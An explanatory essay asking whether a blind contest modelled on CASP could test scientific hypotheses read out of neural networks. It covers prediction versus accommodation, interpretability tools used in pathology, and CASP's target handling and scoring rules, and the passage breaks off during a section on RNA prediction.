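# Could a blind competition like CASP test scientific claims read out of neural networks?

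## Blind prediction and claims read out of a network

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) is a competition in which research groups predict the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other biological molecules before the experimental answers are public. It has run every two years since 1994. Laboratories that have just solved a structure, or expect to solve one soon, keep it private while the organisers give competitors the molecule's sequence. Each structure to be predicted is called a target. Independent assessors then compare the entries with the experimental results, and they may not compete in the part they judge (CASP, 2026). In the 2024 round, 110 research groups from 22 countries made more than 128,000 submissions on 101 targets, according to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, the overview paper for that round.

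Neural networks are now a source of another kind of scientific claim that needs testing. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights, which an automatic training process adjusts until the program does well on examples. Interpretability researchers study the weights and the values that the network computes between input and output (together, the network internals) to find out what it has learned from its data. If the data come from medicine or biology, the findings can suggest a new hypothesis, such as that a visible pattern in a tumour is associated with relapse.

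### Why a prediction counts for more than a fit

A prediction is blind if the predictor submits it before they, or anyone who could tell them, can see the result used to score it. The result may already exist when the prediction is submitted.

*Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988) uses coin tosses to explain the value of such predictions. One person watches 99 tosses, reads the results back, and adds that the 100th toss will be heads. A second person writes down all 100 results in advance, including heads for the last, and the first 99 tosses come out exactly as written. Both people have asserted the same sequence, and the same 99 tosses agree with it. Yet the people Maher asked gave the first person's forecast for the 100th toss a probability of about one half and the second person's a probability near one.

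Maher's explanation is that a successful prediction is evidence about the method behind it. Suppose, for illustration, that a predictor either has a perfect method or is guessing, and that the initial chance of a perfect method is one in a million. A guesser gets 99 coin tosses right with probability 1 in 2⁹⁹, or about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹. After 99 correct predictions, the odds in favour of a perfect method are therefore roughly 6 × 10²³ to one. But reading back 99 known results is just as easy without a method as with one, so the chance of a perfect method stays at one in a million and the forecast for the next toss is barely better than a guess.

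Philosophers have long disputed whether it matters in itself that a hypothesis came before the data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes the objection of the economist John Maynard Keynes, who called the special virtue of prediction imaginary. He argued that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have other grounds for it, that its support comes from those grounds, and that a mere guess gains nothing from having come first. A fit to known data can also be good evidence. Someone who draws many tickets from an urn can make a well-supported estimate of the share that are black, even though the estimate comes from the data.

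A contest needs only the weaker view that successful prediction is a sign of something else worth having, such as a reliable method, so it can leave that dispute unsettled. An assessor seldom knows how many hypotheses an entrant tried and dropped, or how far the entrant adjusted a model to fit an awkward case, but has much less need to know when the prediction is blind.

Protein science ran into this difficulty in the early 1990s. Groups were reporting rapid advances that practical applications did not confirm. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) describes a growing suspicion that some of the successes were "postdiction", in which the predictors already knew the structure. The founders of CASP, Moult, Pedersen and colleagues (1995), wrote in *A Large-Scale Experiment to Assess Protein Structure Prediction Methods* that they thought only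 predictions made without knowing the answers could settle how useful the methods were. In their first round, 35 teams made predictions on 24 targets. "Plenty went wrong", they wrote, and they counted that as the main value of the exercise. They also warned that nobody can judge a method on one example, just as a single correct call of a coin toss hardly separates skill from luck.

### What researchers read from a network

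*EXPOSE* (Witte, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026), a study of prostate cancer, shows how the main tools are used. The team began with an existing network that turns each small patch of a tissue image into 768 numbers, and wanted to use such numbers to predict whether a patient would relapse within five years of surgery. Networks of this kind often do worse on images from a laboratory that uses a different scanner or prepares tissue differently, so the team also assembled 8,141 matched pairs of images, in which the two images came from different protocols.

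They were looking for features. A feature is a direction or unit in a network's internal activity that appears to stand for one recognisable property of the input, such as a cell type or the tint of a stain. The 768 raw numbers are hard to use for this because they mix biology with scanning effects.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to split internal activity into many features, few of them active at once. Witte and colleagues' version turned the 768 numbers, z, into 3,840 features, h, and then rebuilt the original numbers from those features as closely as it could, giving ẑ. Training made the following sum as small as possible:

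‖ẑ − z‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term grows as the reconstruction gets worse. The second, weighted by the constant λ, grows with the total activity of the features, so training pushes most features towards zero on any given image.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen property from a network's internal activity. Witte and colleagues trained one to predict from the 3,840 features which of the two protocols an image came from. They then ranked the features by their weight in the probe and took the highest-ranked ones to carry information about the protocol.

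An intervention changes or removes part of the internal activity to see how the output changes. The team set the top-ranked protocol features to zero, varying the number from 2 to 3,500, and trained a relapse classifier on the rest. Removing them improved predictions across protocols. Because the classifier was trained after the removal, the experiment gives evidence about what information the remaining features hold. In a more typical intervention, a researcher alters a finished network and observes how its output changes.

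According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), probes had their heyday between 2016 and 2019, and by mid-2024 researchers were applying sparse autoencoders to networks with billions of weights. Some features found in tissue-image networks seem to represent biology. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) mentions work that linked features to cell counts, and other work in which pathologists interpreted features to audit a network. If features can represent things pathologists already count, they might also represent things pathologists have not noticed yet.

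### Microscope AI

The proposal to use trained networks this way is called "microscope AI". Researchers would train a network to predict data, look inside it to find out what it has learned, and act on that knowledge themselves. They would not deploy the network to take actions, or even to answer questions.

The proposal goes back under that name to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019). In this post, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, whose forum name is evhub, interprets the views of Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Olah used Google Translate as a comparison. People ordinarily use it for its translations, whereas a microscope would give them access to the knowledge of languages implicit in it.

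The idea predates the post. In an earlier essay, *Visualizing Representations*, Olah compared pictures of a network's internals to the view through a telescope, from which an observer learns something about the telescope and much more about the stars. Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen had discussed similar ideas in the online journal Distill. Olah says their thinking deeply influenced the proposal, and credits Nick Cammarata with coining the term.

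The original motive was safety, since a system that people only inspect takes no actions in the world. Olah did not expect microscopes to compete well with AI agents. According to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, he was betting mostly on other uses of interpretability, such as checking a network for faults before release. His doubt matters less for science, because a pathologist looking for a hypothesis about relapse can inspect a network whether or not other people are building agents.

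A more serious difficulty for the pathologist is that tumour images also record the scanner, the stain and the habits of each hospital, and a network can learn any of these. Olah's essay comes close to this problem with its claim that to understand a model, one has to understand the data it works on.

### Two kinds of claim

A claim read out of a network can be about the model, meaning that the network represents or uses something, or about the world, meaning that what was found in the network also holds in nature. Only evidence from outside the network can settle a claim about the world. In the prostate study, the network's features did reveal the scanning protocol, which is a true claim about the model but has no bearing on how prostate cancer behaves. The team was unlikely to confuse the two kinds of claim because it knew which protocol had produced each image.

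The quirk is often harder to see. The Cancer Genome Atlas, one of the largest public collections of digital pathology images, holds specimens from more than 140 institutions. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that each of its source-site codes stands for one institution and one cancer type, so anyone who can recover the code from an image knows the cancer type without using any biology. *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) says that leading tissue-image networks encode the source institution more strongly than disease status, which, among other effects, inflates estimates of their accuracy.

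Suppose that one hospital supplied most of the aggressive tumours in a collection, and that its stain ran slightly blue. A researcher finds a feature that is active on the aggressive tumours and sets it to zero, and the network's predictions collapse. The researcher can correctly conclude that the network uses this feature to recognise aggressive tumours, but would be wrong to conclude that aggressive tumours take up more of the blue dye. Slides from other hospitals would reveal the error, but slides held back from the same collection would not, even if the researcher had never seen them, because they have the same tint.

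Chance also produces false hypotheses. If a researcher tested 3,840 features for a link to relapse and none had one, statistical tests at the usual 5 per cent level would still flag about 192 of them on average. A researcher who picks the most interesting of the 192 and reports how well it fits is in much the same position as the person reading back the coin tosses.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) draws a similar distinction across the whole field of mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by its internal parts and computations. The paper uses "within-model discovery" for working out how a network represents information and produces its behaviour, and "beyond-model discovery" for using the network as an instrument to learn about the domain its data came from.

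The first kind is already difficult. A probe shows that information is present in a network, but Hu and colleagues stress that the network may not use it. Language networks, for example, can encode grammatical properties that their task does not require. Interventions test use more directly but can mislead about function. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch immediately impairs its singing because it disturbs other circuits downstream, yet the singing recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Similarly, in language networks, later components can partly compensate for a part that researchers have removed. A sparse autoencoder does not provide a single correct list of features either, since training it again on the same network can split the network's activity differently.

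Even if a research team overcomes these problems and describes its network accurately, its claim about the world remains unsettled, because the network may reach its predictions through a different process from the one that generated the data. Hu and colleagues therefore treat a mechanism found in a model first as a source of hypotheses. Interpretability can make those hypotheses more precise by providing definite predictions that new datasets, experiments or measurements could support or refute. They want those tests to be independent of the interpretability analysis and, where possible, of the model itself. In the invented case, that would mean measuring dye uptake in tumours from other hospitals without using a network.

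The paper argues from earlier studies and reports no new experiment, but its central demand for independent evidence is hard to dispute, given how easily a hospital's stain can be mistaken for a disease. It leaves open who should gather that evidence. A team that finds a feature, chooses the test and already knows the data invites the same suspicion that protein prediction faced before CASP began in 1994. CASP dealt with that suspicion by having separate people make the predictions, hold the answers and judge the results. Could a standing contest organized the same way supply independent evidence for hypotheses read out of neural networks?

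## How a CASP round is run and scored

John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis, two of the founders of CASP in 1994, still help to organise it. According to CASP, laboratories supplied 1,300 targets for the first sixteen rounds. Registration for the seventeenth, CASP17, opened on 31 March 2026, and its conference began in Rome on 30 November. CASP spent most of the eight months in between collecting unpublished structures and predictions of them, and the rest comparing the predictions with the structures.

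### Collecting the targets

The laboratories that supply targets determine the targets' structures with X-ray crystallography, nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) or cryo-electron microscopy. For CASP17 they could suggest a target until 10 July by contacting the organisers or by ticking a box when they deposited the structure in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of molecular structures. The archive currently holds back ticked entries for eight weeks.

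CASP's *Target Submission Instructions* require a laboratory to keep its structure private for at least four weeks after submitting it. The laboratory may not post a preprint, publish a conference abstract or put a picture of the structure on a web page until the prediction period for that target closes. It must send in the experimental coordinates, the measured positions of the atoms, by 1 September. CASP will keep these confidential after the assessment if the laboratory wishes. It also invites the laboratories to co-author papers in the journal issue on the round.

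Organisers sometimes drop a target because its experimental structure isn't available in time. In the 2022 round, CASP15, they dropped four of 81 targets for single protein chains for this reason (Kryshtafovych and Rigden, 2023, *To split or not to split*).

The organisers have also become more selective about which structures they use. Their rule of thumb for CASP17 was that a structure is probably too easy if AlphaFold3, a neural network from Google DeepMind that predicts molecular structures, can already model it well. Scores from the round therefore probably understate how well the same methods do on ordinary proteins. In choosing categories, the organisers likewise prefer problems that deep learning has not solved and that matter in practice.

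| CASP17 category | What entrants predict | Assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Immune complexes | An antibody, nanobody or T-cell receptor bound to the molecule it recognises | Dawid Zyla |
| Organic ligand–protein complexes | A small molecule, such as a possible drug, bound to a protein | Janani Durairaj |
| Nucleic acids and complexes | RNA or DNA, alone or with protein | Marta Szachniuk, Maciej Antczak and Eric Westhof |
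| Conformational ensembles | The different shapes that one molecule takes | A team led by Gaetano Montelione |
| Difficult proteins and complexes | Membrane proteins, proteins with few known relatives, and very large assemblies | Ronan Keegan |
| Accuracy estimation | How close a predicted structure is to the real one | No separate assessor on CASP's list |

### Releasing the sequences

From 27 April to 31 July the organisers posted new targets on working days at about 9:30 a.m. Pacific time. Entrants are either servers or human groups. A server is a program that receives the sequence and must return its prediction within 72 hours without human help. A human group may combine software with expert knowledge, and usually has two weeks. The organisers reserve some targets for servers only. Each entrant may submit up to five predicted structures per target, and marks its top choice as number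 1. CASP calls these structures models, but "predicted structure" is the safer term because "model" can also mean a neural network.

CASP's *Target List* (2026) for nucleic acids shows how the organisers handled a target that stopped being blind. They posted M1370, a viral RNA bound to a protein, on 4 June and cancelled it the next day because another group had released a structure. They cancelled one other target on that list because they had posted the wrong sequence.

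Many proteins work as assemblies of several chains. The number of copies of each chain is the assembly's stoichiometry, and a biologist with a new sequence may not know it. CASP17 therefore released its protein targets in two stages, first without the stoichiometry and then, for assemblies, with it. The organisers posted M1435, an assembly of the protein METTL16 and the RNA MALAT1, on 16 July with its stoichiometry marked as unknown. Servers had until 19 July and human groups until 30 July. On 30 July the organisers reposted it as M2435 and stated that it had one copy of each of three different components. The new deadlines were 3 August for servers and 13 August for human groups.

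According to CASP's *Questions and Answers*, entrants also receive a large pool of predicted structures three days after a second release. The structures come from MassiveFold, a tool that runs AlphaFold many times with varied settings, and entrants can use them for the rest of the two weeks. This gives groups with little computing power some of the structures that better-equipped groups could generate themselves.

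The 2024 round, CASP16, tried out the same sequence of releases. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the judges' report on the single-protein category, describes a bacterial enzyme made of six copies of one chain. One group at first guessed twelve copies. Its predicted chains swapped parts with their neighbours, so even the shape of the single chain was wrong. Once the group knew there were six copies, it got the chain's shape right but still fitted the copies together poorly.

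More than 60 per cent of the 28 leading groups did better after learning the stoichiometry, and more than 60 per cent improved again after receiving the MassiveFold pool. But Yuan and colleagues warn that the extra information may not explain all of the improvement. Groups also had more time at each later stage, and many were using the AlphaFold3 web server, which allowed only 20 jobs a day per account, so a group could improve its entry just by running more jobs. Anyone who copies the two-stage design needs a way to separate the effect of new information from the effect of extra time.

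The CASP16 organisers also used an optional task to try to isolate one cause of success. Structure predictors usually start from an alignment, a table that lines up the target's sequence with those of related proteins, and groups put much effort into building better ones. The organisers invited each group to submit a sixth structure built from a standard alignment, so that any remaining differences would come from the network. Few groups did so, because these structures did not count towards the main ranking, and Yuan and colleagues had too little data for firm conclusions.

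### Who took part

By 9 June, about halfway through the prediction season, 269 groups (195 human groups and 74 servers) had registered for CASP17 and made 25,945 submissions (CASP, 2026). The organisers had released 31 protein targets without stoichiometry, 19 assemblies with stoichiometry, 35 RNA targets and five hybrid complexes, which consist of different molecules including at least one RNA or DNA.

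The nucleic-acid list grew to 66 entries by the end of the season, including the two cancelled ones and several molecules that appear more than once. CAPRI, a related contest on how molecules bind to one another, included 54 of the CASP17 complexes in Round 65, which it held jointly with CASP.

A registered group is an entry under one name, so 269 groups does not mean 269 laboratories. Under CASP's *Registration Instructions*, a person may normally belong to one human group and one server group. A laboratory that wants more entries must give a reason, such as testing two different methods, and the organisers can later disqualify extra entries that do not really differ. Without this limit, a laboratory could enter one method ten times with small random changes and publicise the luckiest result. One laboratory can still have several entries, and the top three groups in the CASP16 single-protein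 category all came from the same laboratory.

### Rules for assessors and entrants

CASP bars assessors from entering the category they judge. Entrants may not contact assessors directly and must send any questions to the organisers. Assessors may contact entrants, because they sometimes need to ask how a method worked. For example, Fadini, Studer and Read (2025), in *Model Quality Assessment for CASP16*, noticed that the groups with the best accuracy estimates had submitted them in an unusual format. They contacted those groups and learned that all of them had used AlphaFold3.

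CASP has not always appointed an assessor. In 2016 its own staff and organising committee evaluated one category, proteins with a recognisable relative of known structure, because recent rounds had brought little progress there. They found that the methods had improved noticeably (Kryshtafovych, Monastyrskyy and colleagues, 2018, *Evaluation of the template-based modeling in CASP12*).

Every entrant must also describe its method in an abstract. A group that does not submit one gets no recognition from the assessors and no talk at the conference. The abstracts let assessors look for reasons behind the scores. In CASP16, Yuan and colleagues used 69 of them to sort groups by method and found that groups using AlphaFold3 did better on average than those using only its predecessor, AlphaFold2.

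CASP restricts anonymous entry for much the same reason. Its policy for the thirteenth round (CASP, 2018) required a group to apply for anonymity and still provide a public description of its method, without identifying details. CASP would name the top performers in a category even if they wanted to stay anonymous. A group that published its CASP results elsewhere also lost its anonymity, so that readers could check the publication against the official scores. Otherwise a company could enter in secret, stay silent after a poor result and advertise a good one.

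### Deciding what to score

Assessors have to decide which parts of the predicted and experimental structures to compare. Many proteins consist of compact sections, called domains, joined by flexible links. If a group predicts two domains perfectly but gets the angle between them wrong, a comparison of the whole protein can make the prediction look poor throughout.

CASP therefore divides targets into evaluation units, each made up of one or more domains. Kryshtafovych and Rigden describe how they did this for CASP15. They first removed stretches whose position varied between copies of the chain in the experimental structure. Three programs then proposed domain boundaries. Where the programs disagreed, the organisers looked at the structure, at related proteins and at what the experimentalists knew about its function.

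The organisers then used the submitted predictions to decide which domains to merge. For each pair of domains, they plotted every prediction's weighted score on the two domains separately against its score on the combined pair. They fitted a straight line through the origin and merged the domains if the slope was below 1.2. Suppose predictions typically score 90 on the separate domains and 85 on the pair. The slope is about 1.06, so the domains become one unit. If they score only 60 on the pair, the slope is 1.5 and the domains stay separate. This procedure, with some exceptions, turned 77 targets into 112 evaluation units.

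The method is awkward for a blind test because the organisers settle the exact questions after they have seen the answers. It is also lenient, because when most groups get the angle between two domains wrong, the single-protein score leaves that angle out. The organisers can overrule the method. One CASP15 target was a fusion of two well-known domains, and the plot supported splitting them, but the organisers kept the target whole because the angle between the domains was the only interesting thing to predict.

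### GDT_TS

CASP has used the score GDT_TS (global distance test, total score) since its fourth round, in 2000. It runs from 0 to 100 and compares the positions of the alpha-carbon atoms, of which each amino acid in the chain has one. A program lays the predicted structure over the experimental one, turning and shifting it as a rigid body, and looks for the placement that brings as many alpha-carbons as possible within 1 ångström of their experimental positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.) It repeats the search for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms, and the best placement can be different each time. If P₁, P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the percentages of alpha-carbons within each distance, then

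GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

For an invented protein of 100 amino acids, the best placements might bring 40 alpha-carbons within 1 ångström, 65 within 2, 85 within 4 and 98 within 8. The score would be (40 + 65 + 85 + 98) / 4 = 72. According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, a score above 50 usually means that the overall fold is right, and a score above 80 counts as high accuracy.

The cut-offs limit how much a few bad errors can lower the score. An atom 9 ångströms out of place adds nothing to the score, and neither does one that is off by 90 ångströms. If the score were based on an average of squared distances, the second atom could ruin it for an otherwise good prediction.

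As predictions improved, assessors adopted a stricter test, GDT_HA, a high-accuracy version that halves the cut-offs to 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. If 22 atoms in the invented protein came within 0.5 ångströms, its GDT_HA would be (22 + 40 + 65 + 85) / 4 = 53. The two scores normally differ by 10 to 20 points.

Both scores require superimposing one whole structure on another. A slight bend in the middle of a long protein moves everything beyond it, and the displacement grows with distance from the bend. Consistent with this, Yuan and colleagues found that larger evaluation units tended to get lower scores, and they allowed for size when identifying unusually hard targets.

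### lDDT

The local distance difference test, lDDT, avoids the problem by comparing distances within each structure. For each atom in the experimental structure, a program records the distances to nearby atoms in other amino acids, normally those within 15 ångströms. It then measures the same distances in the predicted structure and calculates the shares that agree to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. The lDDT is the average of these four shares, often multiplied by 100.

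Suppose two atoms are 6.0 ångströms apart in the experiment and 6.8 in the prediction. The 0.8 ångström difference is too large for the strictest tolerance but within the other three, so the prediction gets three quarters of the credit for this pair. The scoring doesn't require laying one structure over the other. If a group gets two domains right but the angle between them wrong, it loses credit only for pairs of atoms near where the domains meet.

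The standard version checks only pairs of atoms that are close together in the experimental structure, so it can miss a false contact, where the prediction puts two atoms close together that are far apart in that structure. This matters most where two proteins meet. To score these interfaces in CASP16, Fadini and colleagues used a variant that also counted contacts found only in the prediction.

Other kinds of target have their own measures. For example, *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, an analysis of that network's entries, uses GDT_TS for single proteins, the related TM-score for nucleic acids, and DockQ, which scores the fit between molecules, for complexes.

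### From scores to a ranking

A GDT_TS of 60 may be excellent on one target and poor on another. To combine targets, CASP converts each raw score into a Z-score, which is the number of standard deviations by which an entry beats the average for that target:

Z = (score − average) / standard deviation

Under the procedure in CASP's *TS Analysis*, the organisers calculate Z-scores for all entries on a target and set aside any below −2. They recalculate the average and standard deviation from the remaining entries, so that a few very poor predictions do not distort the scale. They then raise every Z-score below a chosen floor, either −2 or 0, to that floor. Finally, they add up each group's Z-scores over all the targets.

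The following invented example has ten entries on one target.

| Entries | GDT_TS | First Z | Recalculated Z | With floor −2 | With floor 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 80 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Three | 70 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Three | 60 | −0.20 | −1.22 | −1.22 | 0.00 |
| One | 10 | −2.76 | −7.35 | −2.00 | 0.00 |

At first, the entries that scored 60 look close to average, because the one failed entry lowers the average to 64 and inflates the standard deviation. Without the failed entry, the average is 70, and the entries that scored 60 are clearly below it.

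The floor affects how much risk a group should take. A bold group might get a Z-score of 2 on five targets and −2 or lower on five others, while a steady group gets 0.5 on all ten. With a floor of 0, the bold group wins by 10 points to 5, because its failures count as 0. With a floor of −2, its failures cancel its successes and it loses by 5 points to 0.

Something like this happened to a group called Wallner in the CASP16 ranking by GDT_TS. Wallner predicted all 74 evaluation units. It came sixth with a floor of 0, scoring 33.3 points, but 28th with a floor of −2, scoring 7.4. Its below-average predictions lowered its score by almost 26 points under the stricter floor, so there must have been at least 13 of them. Yang-Server lost only about 4.5 points and came first with either floor. Yet Wallner was one of very few groups to predict the structure of one especially hard viral protein correctly.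 The organizers of a contest meant to find new methods for hard problems would not want such a group to be overlooked in 28th place.

Assessors have defended floors of both 0 and −2. Kryshtafovych and colleagues used 0 in 2016 to avoid punishing groups for trying new strategies. Yuan and colleagues tried both in 2024 and preferred −2, which separated the groups better. By then most groups predicted most single proteins correctly, and the assessors thought consistent success deserved credit.

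The floor also sets the penalty for skipping a target, which is −2 in the stricter CASP16 ranking. One group entered only 36 of the 74 units and had the seventh-best average, but came 58th because it lost 76 points for the 38 it skipped. Ranking by average would create the opposite problem, because a group that entered only one unit would come first.

For the official CASP16 ranking, Yuan and colleagues combined the Z-scores of nine measures:

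Z = ⅙ (GDT_HA + QSE + reLLG) + ⅛ (SphGr + CAD) + ¹⁄₁₆ (GDC_SC + AL0_P + lDDT + MolProbity)

Half the weight goes to the first three. GDT_HA scores the overall structure, QSE scores the group's own accuracy estimates, and reLLG measures how much the prediction would help an experimentalist solve the structure from laboratory data. Most of the others compare local structure, side chains or alignment with the experiment. MolProbity checks whether a structure is physically plausible, without comparing it with the experiment. Each target carried the same total weight however many units it contained.

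The weights are somewhat arbitrary, but most of the measures are correlated, and the leading groups stayed largely the same when the assessors dropped any one measure. Only a much larger weight for MolProbity would have changed the order significantly. The assessors also tested whether the gaps between groups could be due to chance, by drawing 1,000 random resamples of the results and counting how often one group beat another.

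Whatever weights are used, Z-scores only compare entrants with each other, so somebody comes out ahead even if every prediction is bad. To measure progress between rounds, Kryshtafovych and colleagues used raw GDT_TS scores on targets of similar difficulty. They also compared the best predictions with a simple baseline that copied the coordinates of the closest known structure.

### Scoring the entrants' own confidence

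A biologist who uses a predicted structure needs to know which parts to trust. CASP asks entrants to estimate the accuracy of each part of their predictions, and these estimates count towards the ranking. The estimates made up a third of the total score in the category that Kryshtafovych and colleagues assessed in 2016, and a sixth in the 2024 formula.

For years, entrants estimated how many ångströms each atom would be out of place. That distance depends on how the predicted and experimental structures are superimposed, and therefore on evaluation units that are not yet defined when entrants make their estimates. Since 2022, entrants have instead predicted the lDDT, a score that does not require superimposing the structures.

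Fadini and colleagues scored the estimates by taking the difference between the predicted and actual lDDT at each position, squaring the differences, averaging them and taking the square root. If a group predicts 90, 80 and 60 for three amino acids and the true values are 85, 80 and 40, the differences are 5, 0 and 20, and the typical error is √(425/3), or about 12 points. The assessors then turned these errors into Z-scores in the usual way. They did not use a correlation because users read the numbers at face value, and a group that was 20 points too confident everywhere would mislead them despite having a perfect correlation.

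The assessors scored all five of a group's predictions for each target because they thought a group should recognise its bad predictions as well as its good ones. They also tested whether the groups' confidence estimates were useful. Giving less weight to the parts of a prediction in which the group had less confidence raised the prediction's expected value for solving an experimental structure by about 15 per cent on average.

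The results were hard to use for ranking groups, because most groups seemed to have submitted the estimates that AlphaFold2 or AlphaFold3 gave them. One group appeared to have improved on AlphaFold3's estimates, but its advantage disappeared when the assessors removed the three targets, out of 93, on which it did best. Fadini and colleagues suggested that future rounds should rank only groups that do more than resubmit someone else's estimates.

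In a separate task, entrants judge structures that other people have predicted. In CASP16, a simple baseline ranked near the top by giving high scores to structures that resembled many of the others. This method works because the contest supplies hundreds of predictions of the same target, so it can't help a biologist who has only one predicted structure. For CASP17 the organisers dropped single proteins from this task and kept the interfaces in protein complexes. They also began asking entrants to estimate the accuracy of their own nucleic-acid and ligand predictions.

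### What assessors judge by eye

Scores show which targets most groups did badly on, but somebody has to look at the structures to find out why. Yuan and colleagues separated the easy targets from the difficult ones by hand, then studied the difficult ones individually. The viral protein that Wallner got right was a fragment. Most groups had predicted the shape its end has in the full-length protein, but in the experiment the shortened end had folded back on itself. Current methods tend to overlook the effect of cutting a protein short, which an average score would not have revealed.

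Sometimes the experimental structure is itself in doubt. The only NMR target among the CASP16 single proteins had a flexible loop, which groups often predicted as a rigid helix. Yuan and colleagues thought the helix might be a real alternative shape of the protein, though it would take more experiments to find out. They also found that predictions agreed less well with experimental structures that broke more of the rules of protein geometry, and suggested that disagreement with good predictions could help expose experimental errors.

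Assessors may add new measures in each round. This is useful because a measure loses its value when nearly everyone scores well on it, and some measures turn out not to isolate what they should. Yuan and colleagues first judged side chains, the parts of a protein that branch off its backbone, with a standard CASP score. The resulting ranking closely resembled the overall one, probably because the score also depended on backbone position. They then counted side-chain angles within 40 degrees of the experimental value instead. The leading groups remained largely the same, which made the first result more believable.

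This freedom means that an assessor who chooses a measure or a floor after seeing the entries could favour an entrant, even without meaning to. CASP asks assessors to apply the previous round's criteria as well, where possible, so that people can see what difference a change has made. It also publishes the entries, so anyone who dislikes a formula can try another.

### Publication and the conference

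The CASP17 assessors evaluated the entries through the autumn. In November the organisers invited talks from the groups with the most accurate predictions and those with the most interesting methods. They planned to post the results online the day before the conference opened. CASP keeps the submitted structures in open download folders, sorted by category, and papers on the round will appear in a scientific journal.

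Entrants publicise their results before the journal publishes them. On the opening day, Mao and Yang (2026) reported in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had won several first places. The centre had supplied the news. The first places included single-protein structure and the prediction of stoichiometry, and for complexes the team led both the first-stage ranking and the ranking that combined the two stages. Because there are so many categories, stages and measures, several teams can truthfully claim a first place, and a reader has to check which ranking they mean.

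## What CASP has settled and what it has left open

Some CASP results have been so lopsided that the choice of ranking hardly mattered. The clearest were in 2018, when DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, entered a neural network called AlphaFold, and in 2020, when it entered a redesigned successor, AlphaFold2.

### AlphaFold in 2018 and 2020

The hardest targets in 2018 were 43 protein domains with no known structure similar enough to copy. AlphaFold's developers, Senior, Evans and colleagues (2020), reported in *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* that it reached a TM-score of at least 0.7 on 24 of them. The next best group did so on 14. TM-scores run from 0 to 1, and a score above about 0.5 usually means the overall fold is right. CASP counts 2018 as the first round in which predictors got the folds of most proteins right.

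AlphaFold2 won by much more in 2020. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that AlphaFold2's predicted backbones were typically off by 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. AlphaFold2's Z-scores totaled about 244, compared with about 91 for the runner-up, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that AlphaFold2 had matched experimental accuracy on 70 of nearly 100 targets.

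No reasonable choice of measure, weights or floor would have reversed that result. For at least one target, a leak to DeepMind was also hard to imagine, because nobody had the structure beforehand. The laboratory of Andrei Lupas, an assessor in that round, had X-ray data on the protein but had failed for about ten years to work out a structure from them. Lupas told *Nature* that AlphaFold2's prediction gave his team the structure in half an hour.

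The margins have since shrunk. In CASP's *groups analysis* for single proteins in 2024, the four leading groups had average GDT_TS scores of 87.6, 87.6, 87.1 and 87.1. A biologist choosing between them would learn little from their order. The 2024 results are more useful for showing what the field as a whole could and couldn't do.

### Proteins in the 2024 round

The groups in CASP16 used 200 methods, and 56 laboratories in 15 countries supplied the targets. For single proteins, the best predictions were hardly closer to experiment than in 2022, even though AlphaFold3 came out during the round. The organisers' explanation, in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, is that predictions for most proteins probably agree with experiment as closely as experimental error allows.

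A flat score could also mean that the methods have stopped improving, especially since most of them are built around some version of AlphaFold. But two observations favour the organisers' explanation. The number of poor predictions kept falling while the top scores did not change. And on three targets, comparing the predicted and experimental structures with the raw cryo-electron microscopy data allowed an assessor to suggest improvements to the experimental structure.

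Yuan and colleagues found that entrants missed no folds across the evaluation units, and called the prediction of single-domain folds nearly solved. The remaining errors were mostly in large proteins. The best prediction scored below 90 on 21 units, only three of which came from proteins with fewer than 500 amino acids. Proteins embedded in cell membranes did not appear harder to predict, contrary to a common suspicion, although there were only 15 such units over three rounds.

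Predictions of protein complexes became far more accurate between 2020 and 2022, when groups began to apply AlphaFold's methods to complexes. The organisers score each prediction from 0 to 1, giving credit for real contacts between chains and penalising false ones. In 2024 the median of the best scores was around 0.8, slightly higher than in 2022, but the targets may have been a little easier.

Despite that median, some predictions failed badly. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, more than 30 per cent of the targets were highly challenging, and each group got only about a quarter of those right. Antibodies bound to the molecules they recognise were particularly difficult. AlphaFold gets much of its information from proteins that have evolved together, and these pairs usually have not.

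### The dispute over RNA

After AlphaFold2's success with proteins, many people hoped that deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, would also predict RNA structures accurately. CASP first tested this in 2022, when 42 groups submitted predictions for at least one of twelve targets containing RNA. Two teams assessed the entries separately. One came from RNA-Puzzles, an existing series of blind RNA challenges, and used its own methods, while the other adapted CASP's protein scores. Das and Kretsch (2023) report that both teams ranked the same groups highest, that none of these groups used deep learning, and that the deep-learning entries did significantly worse. Direct comparisons with the experimental data supported the rankings.

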